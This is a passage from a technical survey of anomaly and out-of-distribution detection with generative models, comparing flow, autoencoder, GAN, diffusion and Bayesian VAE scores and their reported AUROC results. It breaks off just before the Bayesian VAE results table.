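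One study trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 and split each latent code of 3,072 numbers into parts of 2,688 and 384. Adversarial examples from the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which looks for a small total change to the image, deviated from inliers in both parts. But the deviations apparently cancelled out in the norm of the full code, which looked like an inlier's.

Their remedy is to use the whole code to rebuild the image. In theory, a flow f is exactly invertible, so f⁻¹(f(x)) returns x. In practice, computers round numbers, and the inverse can magnify the rounding errors:

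‖x − f⁻¹(f(x))‖ ≤ L ‖δ_z‖ + ‖δ_x‖

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of f⁻¹ near the input, and δ_z and δ_x are the numerical errors in the two directions. The authors assume that inliers lie on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of images. The density should change abruptly next to this surface, which makes L large for inputs just off it. However, the inequality gives only an upper bound on the error, so a large L allows a large error without guaranteeing one, and the score has to be justified by experiments.

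The method also moves the code before decoding it, by an amount that depends on its distance from the shell. With D for the number of dimensions, the penalised reconstruction error is

R(x) = ‖x − f⁻¹( z + λ ξ(z) z/‖z‖ )‖, where ξ(z) = −sign(‖z‖ − √D) · ((‖z‖ − √D)/√D)²

For CIFAR-10, √D is 55.43 and the authors set λ to 50. An inlier whose norm differs from √D by 0.7, a typical amount, moves by less than 0.01. They also tested projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that limits the change to each pixel value. Codes from the stronger version of PGD had a median norm of 63.87, and a code with that norm moves by about 1.2.

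The table gives AUROC in percent with CIFAR-10 as inliers. Both attacks target a classifier.

| Abnormal inputs | Distance from shell | Reconstruction error | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 84.87 | 92.53 | 93.62 |
| Photographs of living rooms | 91.36 | 95.83 | 97.52 |
| PGD, stronger version | 98.99 | 94.58 | 99.93 |
| CW, weakest version | 51.14 | 96.08 | 95.00 |
| Smoothed noise | 54.80 | 95.80 | 96.64 |
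| Average of all eleven tests | 79.52 | 94.86 | 96.29 |

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 comes from the reconstruction error. The penalty matters more when TinyImageNet provides the inliers, where it raises the average from 79.89% to 97.38%. The tests don't include SVHN, the best-known example of outliers on which likelihood fails. Osada and colleagues concede that an attack would be hard to detect if it kept the image on the manifold and its code in the typical shell.

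### Why position and reconstruction need each other

Autoencoders compress an input to a code and rebuild the input from it, and their usual anomaly score is the reconstruction error. *Anomaly scores for generative models* (Šmídl, Bím and Pevný, 2019) uses a small example to show why neither this error nor the code is enough on its own. The training data lie close to the curve (z², z), with z near 0.5. Suppose an autoencoder has learned the whole curve. It then reconstructs the point (9, 3) perfectly, although the training data contain nothing like it, so only the unusual code z = 3 shows that the point is an anomaly. The point (2, 0.5) is far from the curve, but an encoder that reads off the second coordinate gives it the ordinary code 0.5, so only the reconstruction error shows that it is an anomaly.

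AnoGAN was an early attempt to use both parts of a GAN for this purpose. Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, trained a GAN on scans of healthy retinas. To find a code for a new image, they start from a random one and take 500 gradient steps to reduce

A(x) = 0.9 · Σ |x − G(z)| + 0.1 · Σ |h(x) − h(G(z))|

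G is the generator, and h gives the activations in an intermediate layer of the discriminator, the GAN's second network. The first sum compares pixels and the second compares features. The value at the end of the search is the anomaly score.

The training set had a million small patches from 270 healthy scans. The test set had 8,192 patches from ten healthy and ten diseased eyes, and a patch counted as abnormal if experts had marked at least one pixel as retinal fluid. AnoGAN reached an AUROC of 89%, compared with 73% for an adversarially trained autoencoder and 72% for the discriminator's own output. An earlier form of the feature term gave 88%, and the authors attribute the small difference to how well the pixel term works alone.

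AnoGAN's formula contains no term for how probable the final code is. It measures how closely the generator can reproduce an image from a code found by the search, so the code's position matters only for reconstruction. AnoGAN is also slow, because every patch needs its own search. Later detectors avoid the search by using GANs with an encoder.

### Probability along a learned manifold

*Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Adversarial Autoencoders* (Pidhorskyi, Almohsen and colleagues, 2018) combines an input's latent position and its reconstruction error into one probability. The model is an autoencoder trained with two discriminators, one that pushes the codes towards a standard normal distribution and one that pushes the decoded images to look real.

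The decoder f traces out a curved surface in image space, and the method treats an input x as a point x′ on that surface plus noise that has pushed it off. To find x′, it encodes x and decodes the result. Near x′, it replaces the surface by a flat one, using the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every latent coordinate. The probability then splits into a part along the surface and a part away from it:

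p(x) ≈ p_Z(z) / (s₁ s₂ … s_m) · p(x − x′)

The s values are the singular values of the Jacobian, which measure how strongly the decoder stretches space in m perpendicular directions. If it stretches one direction by a factor of 4 and leaves the others unchanged, the same probability covers four times the volume, so the density falls to a quarter. The authors estimate p_Z from the training codes. They estimate the last factor from a histogram of how far training images lie from the surface, assuming that the noise is equally likely in every direction.

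Their main experiment used one MNIST digit as the inlier class and the other digits as outliers. F1, which is 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R, fell from 0.983 when outliers made up 10% of the test set to 0.939 when they made up half. This decline suggests that F1 treats inliers as the positive class. If so, the scores are less impressive than they look, because accepting every image would give 0.947 with 10% outliers and 0.667 with 50%. AUROC is more informative here, and it stayed at about 98% for every mix, compared with about 93% for a plain autoencoder's reconstruction error and 95% to 96% for the same method with a VAE.

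The score that Šmídl and colleagues proposed a year later is very similar. It assumes normally distributed noise with variance σ² instead of a histogram:

log p(x) = log p_Z(z) − Σ log s_i − ‖x − x′‖² / 2σ² + constant

On the curve, the first term catches the point (9, 3) and the third catches (2, 0.5). The paper's account mistakenly counts the middle term twice, because it calculates the stretch from the squares of the singular values.

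The authors compared the score with reconstruction error on ten small tabular datasets, such as medical measurements. They trained up to 280 autoencoders for each split of each dataset. When they used labelled anomalies to choose among these models, the new score had the higher AUROC on all ten datasets. When they chose without labels, it did on nine. The anomalies were deliberately easy to detect, and the comparison included no images. The authors note that a simple nearest-neighbour method often beats VAEs and GANs at this task. They did not test that method, so it is unclear whether autoencoders using the new score can match it.

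### Density in latent and error space

*LatentOut* (Angiulli, Fassetti and Ferragina, 2023) appends the reconstruction error to the latent code and estimates how densely the training data fill this larger space. It treats an input in a sparse region as an outlier. Unlike multiplying probabilities, this method doesn't require a model of the noise.

The joint density of code and reconstruction error can treat the same error differently depending on where the code lies. Suppose two images both have an error of 0.3. The first has a code in a region where training images usually have errors around 0.3, perhaps because they contain fine texture. The second has a code among plain images with errors around 0.05. Reconstruction error alone gives both images the same score, but the joint density identifies the second as unusual.

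Angiulli and colleagues report that LatentOut detects anomalies better than reconstruction error does. They first applied it to VAEs, whose smooth latent spaces can generalise so well that the decoder also reconstructs anomalies. *Detecting Anomalies with LatentOut* (2022) extends the approach to other architectures, including newer GANs, and reports that every variant improved on the method it was added to. Both results compare LatentOut with the methods it builds on, so they don't show whether it beats the manifold probabilities.

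Later work keeps the joint space but changes the density estimator. *Latent Anomaly Detection Through Density Matrices* (2024) appends two measures of reconstruction to the latent code: the Euclidean distance between input and output and the cosine of the angle between them. Other work drops the Gaussian prior. *Anomaly detection through latent space restoration using vector-quantized variational autoencoders* (2020) represents medical scans by discrete codes and learns their distribution with an autoregressive model. It reports better results on brain and abdominal scans than VAE reconstruction error gives.

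### Comparing groups of inputs

If a flow has learned its training data well, the codes of inliers follow a standard normal distribution. Checking this requires a group of codes rather than a single one. *Revisiting Flow Generative Models for Group-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jiang, Sun and Yu, 2022) uses such a check to detect groups of out-of-distribution inputs.

One method encodes a group of images and projects the codes onto a random direction, which turns each code into one number. For inliers, these numbers should follow a one-dimensional standard normal. The method compares the two using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between their cumulative distribution functions. The score is the average of this distance over several random directions (50 in the experiments with RealNVP). Real flows do not produce perfectly normal codes, so a second version replaces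 the normal with the projected codes of the training images. Without this correction, the score could have an AUROC near zero for clothes against digits with Glow.

Groups are easier to classify than single inputs because averaging their scores reduces random variation. Suppose a score is normally distributed for both inliers and outliers, and is on average half a standard deviation higher for outliers. The AUROC for single inputs is then 64%. Averaging over ten inputs shrinks the random variation by a factor of √10 and raises the AUROC to 87%, and with a hundred inputs it exceeds 99.9%. As with batches in the typicality test, mixed groups lose this advantage. If only one of the ten inputs is an outlier, the AUROC drops to about 54%.

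A group of inputs can also reveal patterns that no single input shows. Jiang and colleagues drew inliers and outliers from two-dimensional normal distributions that differed only in the sign of their correlation, +0.5 or −0.5. Both distributions are densest at the origin and overlap heavily. Likelihood reached 57% on single points, while the group test reached 67% with ten points, 77% with twenty and 97% with a hundred.

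To judge a single image, they rotated, cropped and recoloured it to make a group of images. The table gives AUROC in percent for RealNVP, with the version that uses training codes.

| Inliers | Outliers | Groups of 5 | Groups of 10 | One image, 40 versions | Likelihood of one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 99 | 100 | 81 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 83 | 98 | 82 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 77 | 90 | 57 | 65 |
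| CIFAR-10 | Indoor and outdoor scenes (LSUN) | 62 | 70 | 48 | 60 |

Much of the advantage disappears once forty versions of one image are no longer counted as forty independent samples. Only the SVHN result is clearly better than likelihood. The likelihood baseline is also unstable, since its AUROC for clothes against digits is 80% here but 10.8% in the experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues, who also used RealNVP.

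Using latent codes improves detection beyond the gain from testing inputs in groups. With SVHN as inliers and CIFAR-10 as outliers, the same test in groups of ten reached 62% on raw pixels and 98% on RealNVP codes. But a better generative model didn't always make a better detector. A small Glow scored 99% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while a larger one that generated more realistic images scored 95%. The authors also chose how long to train each flow by how well their own test performed on validation data. They trained Glow for 2 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 200 on SVHN.

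### Latent distance depends on the coordinates

A more basic problem for all scores that measure distance or density among codes is that a generative model does not determine its latent coordinates uniquely. We can replace each code z with u = h(z), where h is any invertible map, and replace the decoder f with one that first undoes h. The new model produces the same images with the same probabilities, but the distances between codes can change, as *A prior-based approximate latent Riemannian metric* (2021) points out.

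Requiring a standard normal prior does not remove this freedom. In two dimensions, one can rotate each circle around the origin by an angle that depends on its radius r, such as 180° × (r − 1). A standard normal distribution is the same in every direction, so these rotations leave it unchanged. But they keep the code (1, 0) in place and move (2, 0) to (−2, 0), which increases the distance between the two codes from 1 to 3. These rotations preserve norms, but Le Lan and Dinh's construction, which swaps the densities of two points under a normal distribution, changes norms as well. Training with a particular encoder may favour some coordinates, but the distribution of images does not determine which coordinates are right.

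One answer is to measure how much the decoded image changes instead of how far the code moves. If J(z) is the decoder's Jacobian, a small step dz changes the image by J(z) dz, whose length is

√( dzᵀ G(z) dz ), with G(z) = J(z)ᵀ J(z)

G is called the pullback metric because it carries distance in image space back to latent space. On the curve (z², z), the Jacobian is (2z, 1), so a step of 0.1 in z has a length of about 0.14 near z = 0.5 and 0.61 near z = 3. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its small steps, and the distance between two codes is the length of the shortest path between them.

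Relabelling the latent coordinates leaves this distance unchanged. If the new coordinates double the length of every step, they also halve the decoder's derivatives, so the product stays the same. By the chain rule, the same holds for any smooth invertible map. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) proves that data can determine distances of this kind under weak assumptions. Straight-line latent distances can be determined only if the decoder has no curvature.

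The manifold probabilities already contain part of this answer. The product of the singular values s₁ s₂ … s_m equals √det G, the factor by which the decoder stretches volume. Relabelling the latent coordinates changes p_Z(z) and this product by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Šmídl and colleagues mistakenly square the singular values, which makes the ratio depend on the coordinates again. LatentOut's density in latent and error space has no such correction, so relabelling can change which inputs lie in sparse regions.

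*Latent Space Oddity* (2017) derives the expected metric for a VAE whose decoder returns a mean and a standard deviation for each pixel. The metric is the sum of two terms of the form JᵀJ, one for the means and one for the standard deviations, so paths are longer through regions where the decoder's uncertainty rises steeply. Whether these regions lie at the edge of the training data depends on how well the decoder has learned its own uncertainty. *Curveball Steering* (2026) instead handles uncertainty by averaging the metric over several decoders.

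The computation required is an obstacle to using the metric as a score, since it involves searching for the shortest path and calculating the decoder's derivatives at every code along a path. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) calls the full set of singular values intractable for large latent spaces and estimates only the largest ones. *Beyond Local Linearity* (2026) describes the pullback metric as a standard tool for studying generative models, but the uses it lists are mainly interpolating, measuring distances along the data and diagnosing distortion, not detecting outliers.

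The metric also has the same faults as whatever distance it pulls back. Pixel distance, for example, can be large between a finely textured image and the same image shifted by one pixel, even though a person would hardly see the difference. *Pulling back information geometry* (2021) instead uses the Fisher–Rao metric from statistics to measure how much the decoder's output distribution changes.

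## What do diffusion models offer as a source of scores?

A VAE maps each input to a single distribution of latent codes, which all decode to much the same image. A diffusion model estimates the clean image at every noise level and can trace a path from each image to pure noise. A detector can therefore measure how well the model removes noise, how the path bends, or how the model's output changes when the image changes slightly.

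### Noise removal and paths

During training, the model receives images mixed with normally distributed noise ε:

x_t = α_t x + σ_t ε

As the noise level t rises, α_t falls from 1 towards 0 and σ_t rises from 0 towards 1. The network takes x_t and t and predicts the noise. Its prediction ε̂ gives an estimate of the clean image:

x̂ = (x_t − σ_t ε̂) / α_t

Suppose α_t is 0.8, σ_t is 0.6, a clean pixel has the value 0.5 and its noise is 1. The noisy pixel is then 1.0. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, the estimate of the clean pixel is 0.575.

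The same prediction also shows the direction in which noisy images become more probable, because −ε̂/σ_t approximates the gradient of their log-density. Papers on diffusion models call this gradient "the score", but this report uses "score" in a different sense.

A diffusion model can turn a clean image into noise by adding the noise it predicts, instead of random noise, in small steps. Each image then follows a single path that ends close to pure noise, and following the path backwards recovers the image. The end point is a latent code of the same size as the image, as in a normalizing flow. Tracking how the steps expand or shrink volume also gives a likelihood for the image.

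Diffusion models, like flows, can assign higher likelihoods to outliers than to normal inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) measured an AUROC of 9.1% when they used the likelihood of a model trained on CIFAR-10 to detect SVHN images as outliers. They based their score on the diffusion path instead.

### The speed and curvature of a path

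Their method, DiffPath, takes ten steps from an image towards noise and records ε̂ at each. The length of ε̂ measures how fast the path moves, and the change in ε̂ from one step to the next approximates how sharply it bends. The simplest version reduces the path to one number:

C(x) = √( Σ_t ‖Δε̂_t / Δt‖² )

DiffPath computes C for the inlier training images, estimates the density of these values, and flags inputs whose value is rare. It can therefore flag a path for being too straight as well as too curved.

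The diffusion model does not have to be trained on the inliers. Heng and colleagues found that models trained on ImageNet or CelebA also turned images from other datasets into approximate noise, so a new set of inliers only requires fitting a new density to the path statistics. With a model trained on ImageNet, the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 inliers from SVHN outliers was 85.6% using the path's speed and 96.5% using its curvature.

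The theoretical argument for DiffPath is weaker than this result. Heng and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two distributions depends on the squared difference between their gradients along the path. DiffPath compares only the lengths of vectors, which can be equal when the vectors differ. A photograph and its negative have mirror-image paths, and the one-number version cannot tell them apart (its AUROC is exactly 50%). Heng and colleagues address this by using six numbers: the sums of the first, second and third powers of the entries of ε̂, and the same sums for the changes in ε̂. The odd powers keep the signs, and the AUROC rises to 99.4%.

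In the paper's example with normal distributions, speed also can't distinguish datasets whose centres are equally far from the origin. If the data are centred at a, the path moves at a speed of ‖a‖e^(−t). Data centred at (3, 0) and at (0, 3) therefore have equally fast paths, although the two distributions barely overlap. The norm of a latent code has the same weakness.

In twelve tests with CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA as inliers, the six-number version of DiffPath averaged 93.1% with a model trained on CelebA and 85.0% with a model trained on ImageNet. An untrained network averaged 50.1%. The CelebA model had an advantage because CelebA was also the inlier dataset in four tests and the outlier dataset in two. The ImageNet result is therefore a better guide to how one model performs on unfamiliar datasets. An earlier method, MSMA, averaged 94.5% using gradients at several noise levels, but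 it needs a separate model for each inlier dataset. DiffPath does poorly on near outliers. The CelebA model reached only 59.0% when the inliers were CIFAR-10 and the outliers were CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs in a hundred other classes.

Heng and colleagues also describe an error that could affect other comparisons. Their ImageNet model takes 64 by 64 pixel images. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images to this size blurs them, but shrinking the larger CelebA portraits does not, so a detector can separate the datasets by blur alone. With this error, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 99.9%. When the team shrank the portraits to 32 by 32 pixels before enlarging both sets, this AUROC fell to 50.2%, and the average over all twelve tests fell from 94.2% to 85.0%.

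### Likelihood and local dimension

Speed and curvature don't use the likelihood, but *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) uses it alongside a second measurement, the local intrinsic dimension. This is the number of directions in which the data extend around a point. For example, points on a circle drawn on paper have a local dimension of 1, even though the paper has two dimensions.

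Density can be high in a region with very little probability if the data vary very little in some direction. In an example adapted from the paper, a three-dimensional model generates data from two clouds. One is a thin disc with a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.00001 in the third. The other is a needle with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.00001 in the other two.

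| | Disc (inliers) | Needle (outliers) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of generated samples | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| Density at the centre | 6,350 | 63,500 |
| Volume (share divided by density) | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Local dimension | 2 | 1 |

The needle is ten times as dense as the disc, but its volume is 100,000 times smaller, so only one sample in 10,000 comes from it. A point at the centre of the needle has a higher likelihood than any inlier, but its low local dimension shows that it is abnormal. The detector therefore passes an input only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high.

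This explains why the paradox affects simple outliers but not complex ones. If outliers occupied more dimensions than inliers, a high density would give them a large share of the probability, and the model would generate them. The argument does not explain why a model puts high density on house numbers in particular. Kamkari and colleagues rely on earlier work to explain that, including the finding that flows predict pixels from their neighbours.

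They also disagree with Zhang and colleagues, who attribute the failure to badly fitted models. In several cases, outliers had higher likelihoods than images generated by the model itself. If the generated images are the inliers, the model's density is by definition their true density, so a poor fit cannot explain the result.

To estimate the dimension with a diffusion model, one adds a little noise to the image many times and computes the gradient at each noisy copy. The gradients point back towards the surface on which the data lie, so they span the directions perpendicular to it. Near a point on a circle, they all lie along the radius, so they span one direction, and subtracting this from the plane's two dimensions gives the circle's dimension, 1. For images, one collects the gradients in a matrix, counts its singular values above a threshold, and subtracts the count from the number of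 pixel values. The threshold is chosen by matching the estimates on training images to those of a standard nearest-neighbour method.

The table gives AUROC in percent for diffusion models. The reconstruction score measures how much an image changes when noise is added and the model then removes it.

| Inliers | Outliers | Likelihood | Likelihood and dimension | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
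| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 24.0 | 91.2 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.4 | 94.4 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 36.0 | 64.8 | 63.0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 98.4 |

The figures for the combined rule are optimistic. Many pairs of thresholds produce the same rate of false alarms. At each rate, Kamkari and colleagues take the pair that catches the most outliers, then compute the area under the resulting curve. A developer without outliers could not choose these pairs. The thresholds can also be set to ignore the dimension, so the combined rule can never score below likelihood on this measure, as the last row illustrates. Even so, choosing thresholds this way could not raise the result from 6.4% to 94.4% unless the dimension separated the two datasets well.

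### Density in a classifier's feature space

A diffusion model can also estimate density in a different space. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a diffusion model on feature vectors from ResNet-18, an image classifier. Each vector contained the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer for one image.

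By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best possible score is the ratio of the outlier density to the inlier density. If outliers are uniformly distributed, the numerator is constant, so ranking by low inlier density is optimal. Whether outliers are uniform depends on the choice of coordinates, as density itself does. The authors suspect that a suitable representation always exists, but finding it would require some knowledge of where the outliers lie.

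They tested three scores. The first is the log-density of the feature vector. The second is the log-density, under a normal distribution, of the end point of the vector's path, which depends only on that point's distance from the centre. The third uses the classifier's five most likely classes and measures the diffusion model's error in predicting noise when conditioned on each class. An input counts as normal if one class gives a clearly smaller error than the others.

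The table gives AUROC in percent. The last column is the best of six existing detectors that use the same classifier.

| Inliers | Outliers | Density | End point | Class comparison | Best existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 87.29 | 89.36 | 87.67 | 90.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 91.74 | 92.54 | 90.39 | 93.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 76.23 | 75.87 | 79.54 | 81.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 79.38 | 78.05 | 76.76 | 82.92 |
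| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near | 52.24 | 59.09 | 80.93 | 83.69 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far | 63.83 | 71.05 | 85.72 | 93.90 |

For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, density in feature space reached 93.28%, while the diffusion models of pixels stayed below 10%. But much of this performance may come from the labels used to train the classifier, as with the flow that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on EfficientNet features. A score based on the distance to the nearest training features, with no generative model, reached 92.67% on the same pair and beat the density score on both groups of CIFAR-10 outliers.

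The ImageNet results show that a good representation is not enough. The diffusion model's density performed close to chance on near outliers, while a simple normal distribution fitted to the same features reached 70.89%. Järve and colleagues suggest that their diffusion model was too small to capture 200 classes. Their final formula for the path also contains a noise coefficient g where its derivation requires g². If the code contains the same error, the computed densities are wrong.

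### DUO: reconstruction and sensitivity

Reconstruction error was one of the stronger baselines for Kamkari and colleagues, but it can fail in the same direction as likelihood. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, explain why by splitting the average difference in squared error between outliers and inliers into two parts:

error(outliers) − error(inliers) = (U_out − U_in) + M

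U is the error that would remain if each dataset had its own perfect denoiser. It is smaller for simple images because what lies under the noise is easier to infer. M is the extra error on outliers that comes from training the model on inliers, and it is never negative. With CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as inliers and house numbers as outliers, U was so much lower for the house numbers that M offset only 18% to 51% of the difference. Reconstruction error alone therefore had an AUROC of 14.8% and 12.2% on these pairs.

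A one-dimensional version of the paper's theoretical model illustrates why the denoiser's slope may be worth measuring as well as its reconstruction error. Suppose the inliers are the values −1 and 1, the outliers are 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The best denoiser for the inliers returns tanh(y) for a noisy value y. It reconstructs the outlier perfectly, returning 0 for 0, but returns only 0.76 for the inlier 1. Its slope is 1 at the outlier and 0.42 at the inlier, because a small change in y near the midpoint has a large effect on which inlier is more plausible. The higher slope therefore shows that the outlier lies between two groups of inliers, even though its reconstruction error makes it look normal.

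DUO measures both. For the slope, it adds noise to an image, moves the noisy image slightly forwards and backwards along 32 random directions, and records how the activations in one intermediate layer change. The sensitivity score is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of the covariance of these changes, so it captures the directions of strongest response. DUO uses an intermediate layer because later layers can cancel the differences. In the paper's tests on trained networks, intermediate layers usually separated outliers better than the output did.

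The method then puts both measurements on a common scale, using their means and standard deviations on inliers, and combines them:

S(x) = γ · reconstruction + (1 − γ) · sensitivity

Javid and colleagues tune the method without real outliers. They rotate and flip inliers to create artificial outliers, and choose the layer whose sensitivity best separates them from the unaltered inliers. The same altered images help to set γ, which ranged from 0.21 for CIFAR-10 to 0.51 for CelebA. They choose the three noise levels at which the sensitivity of unaltered inliers varies least relative to its mean.

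The main test takes each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA in turn as inliers and the other three as outliers. The baselines are five likelihood-based methods and seven based on diffusion models. The best of them, EigenScore, measures uncertainty at the network's output. The table gives AUROC in percent for selected pairs.

| Inliers | Outliers | Reconstruction only | Sensitivity only | DUO | EigenScore |
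|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 14.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 81.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 86.1 | 87.6 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 69.7 | 50.1 | 54.4 | 42.7 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.3 | 86.1 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| Average of all twelve pairs | | 70.4 | 85.6 | 89.7 | 83.8 |

The two measurements complement each other when only one of them fails, as with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They do not help much with CIFAR-100 against CelebA, where DiffPath reached 88.7%. Each pair uses only 500 inliers and 500 outliers, so an AUROC near 88% is uncertain by about two points either way. The difference between DUO and EigenScore on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is therefore little evidence that one is better.

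DUO also had the highest average on three smaller benchmarks. For near outliers, it scored 83.5% against 79.4% for EigenScore. With larger photographs of human faces as inliers, and animal faces and microscope images as outliers, it scored 99.9% against 82.6% for the next best method. With ImageNet as inliers, it scored 88.2% against 73.2% for the next best. Selecting the layer and noise levels with real outliers from one other dataset, instead of artificial ones, raised DUO's average on the main test from 89.7% to 92.0%, so the artificial outliers did not select the best settings.

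### The same baselines in different papers

DUO's lead depends on how well the competing methods were run in its experiments. Nine of its twelve pairs also appear in the DiffPath paper, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, over these nine pairs. DDPM-OOD is a reconstruction method, and LMD hides parts of an image and has the model fill them in.

| Method | Reported by Heng and colleagues | Reported by Javid and colleagues |
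|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 74.2 | 88.6 |
| LMD | 86.8 | 81.6 |
| DiffPath, model of CelebA | 91.8 | 81.3 |
| MSMA | 92.8 | not tested |
| EigenScore | not tested | 92.5 |
| DUO | not tested | 96.9 |

The results for DDPM-OOD and DiffPath differ by more than ten points between the papers, enough to reverse their order. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN alone, DDPM-OOD scored 39.0% in one paper and 94.4% in the other. DUO still has the highest average when each method's better figure is used, but its lead over DiffPath shrinks from about 16 points to 5. It leads MSMA, which the DUO paper left out, by about 4. These margins are only a rough guide because the two papers used different trained models and test images.

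### Cost per input

Most of the time needed to compute these scores goes to running the network repeatedly. The times below come from Javid and colleagues, who tested six methods on single images with the same graphics processor.

| Method | Network evaluations per input | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 |
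| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 |
| Feature density or end point | about 200, on a small network | not reported |
| Class comparison on features | 100, on a small network | not reported |
| Likelihood and dimension | over 3,072 for a 32-by-32 colour image | not reported |

DUO needs almost twenty times as many evaluations as DiffPath but is just as fast, because it can run most of them in parallel, whereas each step along DiffPath's path depends on the one before. The dimension estimate takes a lot of computation because it needs more gradients than the image has pixel values, and calculating the likelihood adds to this.

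None of the main experiments on DiffPath, the dimension test, feature densities or DUO includes adversarial examples. Results on separating inliers from other datasets are weak evidence of how well these methods would detect attacks, because an attack may change an inlier only slightly, and several of their scores are already close to chance on near outliers.

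## Why do repeated likelihood estimates vary more for outliers?

The level of a VAE's likelihood is often misleading, but the spread of repeated estimates for the same image can help identify outliers. In several experiments, this spread was much larger for outliers than for inliers. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, 2019) explained this as disagreement between models that fit the training data equally well. A later experiment in Glazunov's thesis suggests that most of the useful spread has another source.

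### Models that fit the same data

Decoders that fit the same training images must give similar likelihoods to familiar inputs, but their likelihoods for unfamiliar inputs can differ because the training images don't constrain them. Similarly, curves fitted through the same points nearly coincide among those points and diverge away from them. Uncertainty about which decoder weights are right is called epistemic uncertainty.

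Bayesian inference describes it with a distribution over the weights θ, given the training data D:

p(θ|D) ∝ p(D|θ) p(θ)

A Bayesian VAE draws M sets of weights from this distribution, which gives M models and M likelihoods for each input. Averaging the likelihoods would not make them reliable for detecting outliers, as Nalisnick and colleagues found with five flows. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato therefore measure how much the likelihoods differ. They point out that perfect density models would all assign an outlier a low likelihood, so the method relies on the models being imperfect in different ways.

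### Three ways to sample the weights

Nobody can compute p(θ|D) exactly for a neural network. Glazunov and Zarras (2022), in *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?*, compared three approximations for the decoder's weights:

- Bayes by Backprop replaces each weight by a normal distribution with a learned mean and standard deviation. It treats weights as a VAE treats codes: training draws them at random and maximises a lower bound that balances fit to the data against distance from a prior.
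- Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle moving over a landscape, in which better-fitting weights lie lower. The particle has momentum, and small batches of data provide noisy estimates of the slope. It spends most of its time in low places, and the method saves its positions as samples.
- Stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) follows the weights during ordinary training and fits a normal distribution to them. New decoders come from this distribution. Its mean is the running average of the weights, and its covariance comes from the last 40 passes through the data.

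Training took 1,628 minutes with Bayes by Backprop, 1,473 with SGHMC and 371 with SWAG, compared with 345 for an ordinary VAE.

### From many likelihoods to one score

Let ℓ_m = log p(x|θ_m) be the log-likelihood from model m. Choi, Jang and Alemi used the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC) to detect outliers in *WAIC, but Why?* (2018). It subtracts the variance between models from their mean:

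WAIC(x) = mean(ℓ_m) − var(ℓ_m)

An input with a low WAIC counts as an outlier. The next two scores ignore the mean. They first turn the likelihoods into weights that add up to one:

w_m = p(x|θ_m) / Σ_k p(x|θ_k)

If all M models were equally plausible beforehand, w_m is the probability of model m after seeing x. The disagreement score of Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato is

D(x) = 1 / Σ_m w_m²

It equals M if all the models give the same likelihood and 1 if a single model has all the weight, so it roughly counts the models that remain plausible. A low value means that x would greatly change one's beliefs about the model parameters, which should happen with outliers.

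Glazunov and Zarras added two scores. One is the entropy of the same weights, which is also low for outliers, and the other is the standard deviation of the log-likelihoods, which is high for them:

H(x) = −Σ_m w_m log w_m

S(x) = √( Σ_m (ℓ_m − mean(ℓ))² / (M − 1) )

An example with four models shows how the scores can differ:

| | Log-likelihoods | WAIC | Disagreement | Entropy | Standard deviation |
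|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inlier | −100, −101, −100, −101 | −100.8 | 3.30 | 1.28 | 0.58 |
| Outlier | −60, −65, −70, −65 | −81.7 | 1.03 | 0.08 | 4.08 |

The outlier is a simple image with a high likelihood. The last three scores identify it correctly, but WAIC does not, because the variance penalty of 16.7 is smaller than the outlier's lead of 35.5 in mean log-likelihood. Once the best model leads by a few units, the disagreement and entropy scores are close to their minimum, while the standard deviation keeps growing.

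### Results with 200 decoders

Glazunov and Zarras sampled 200 decoders and tested each pair of datasets in both directions, using 5,120 test images. The table gives AUROC, in percent, for Bayes by Backprop.

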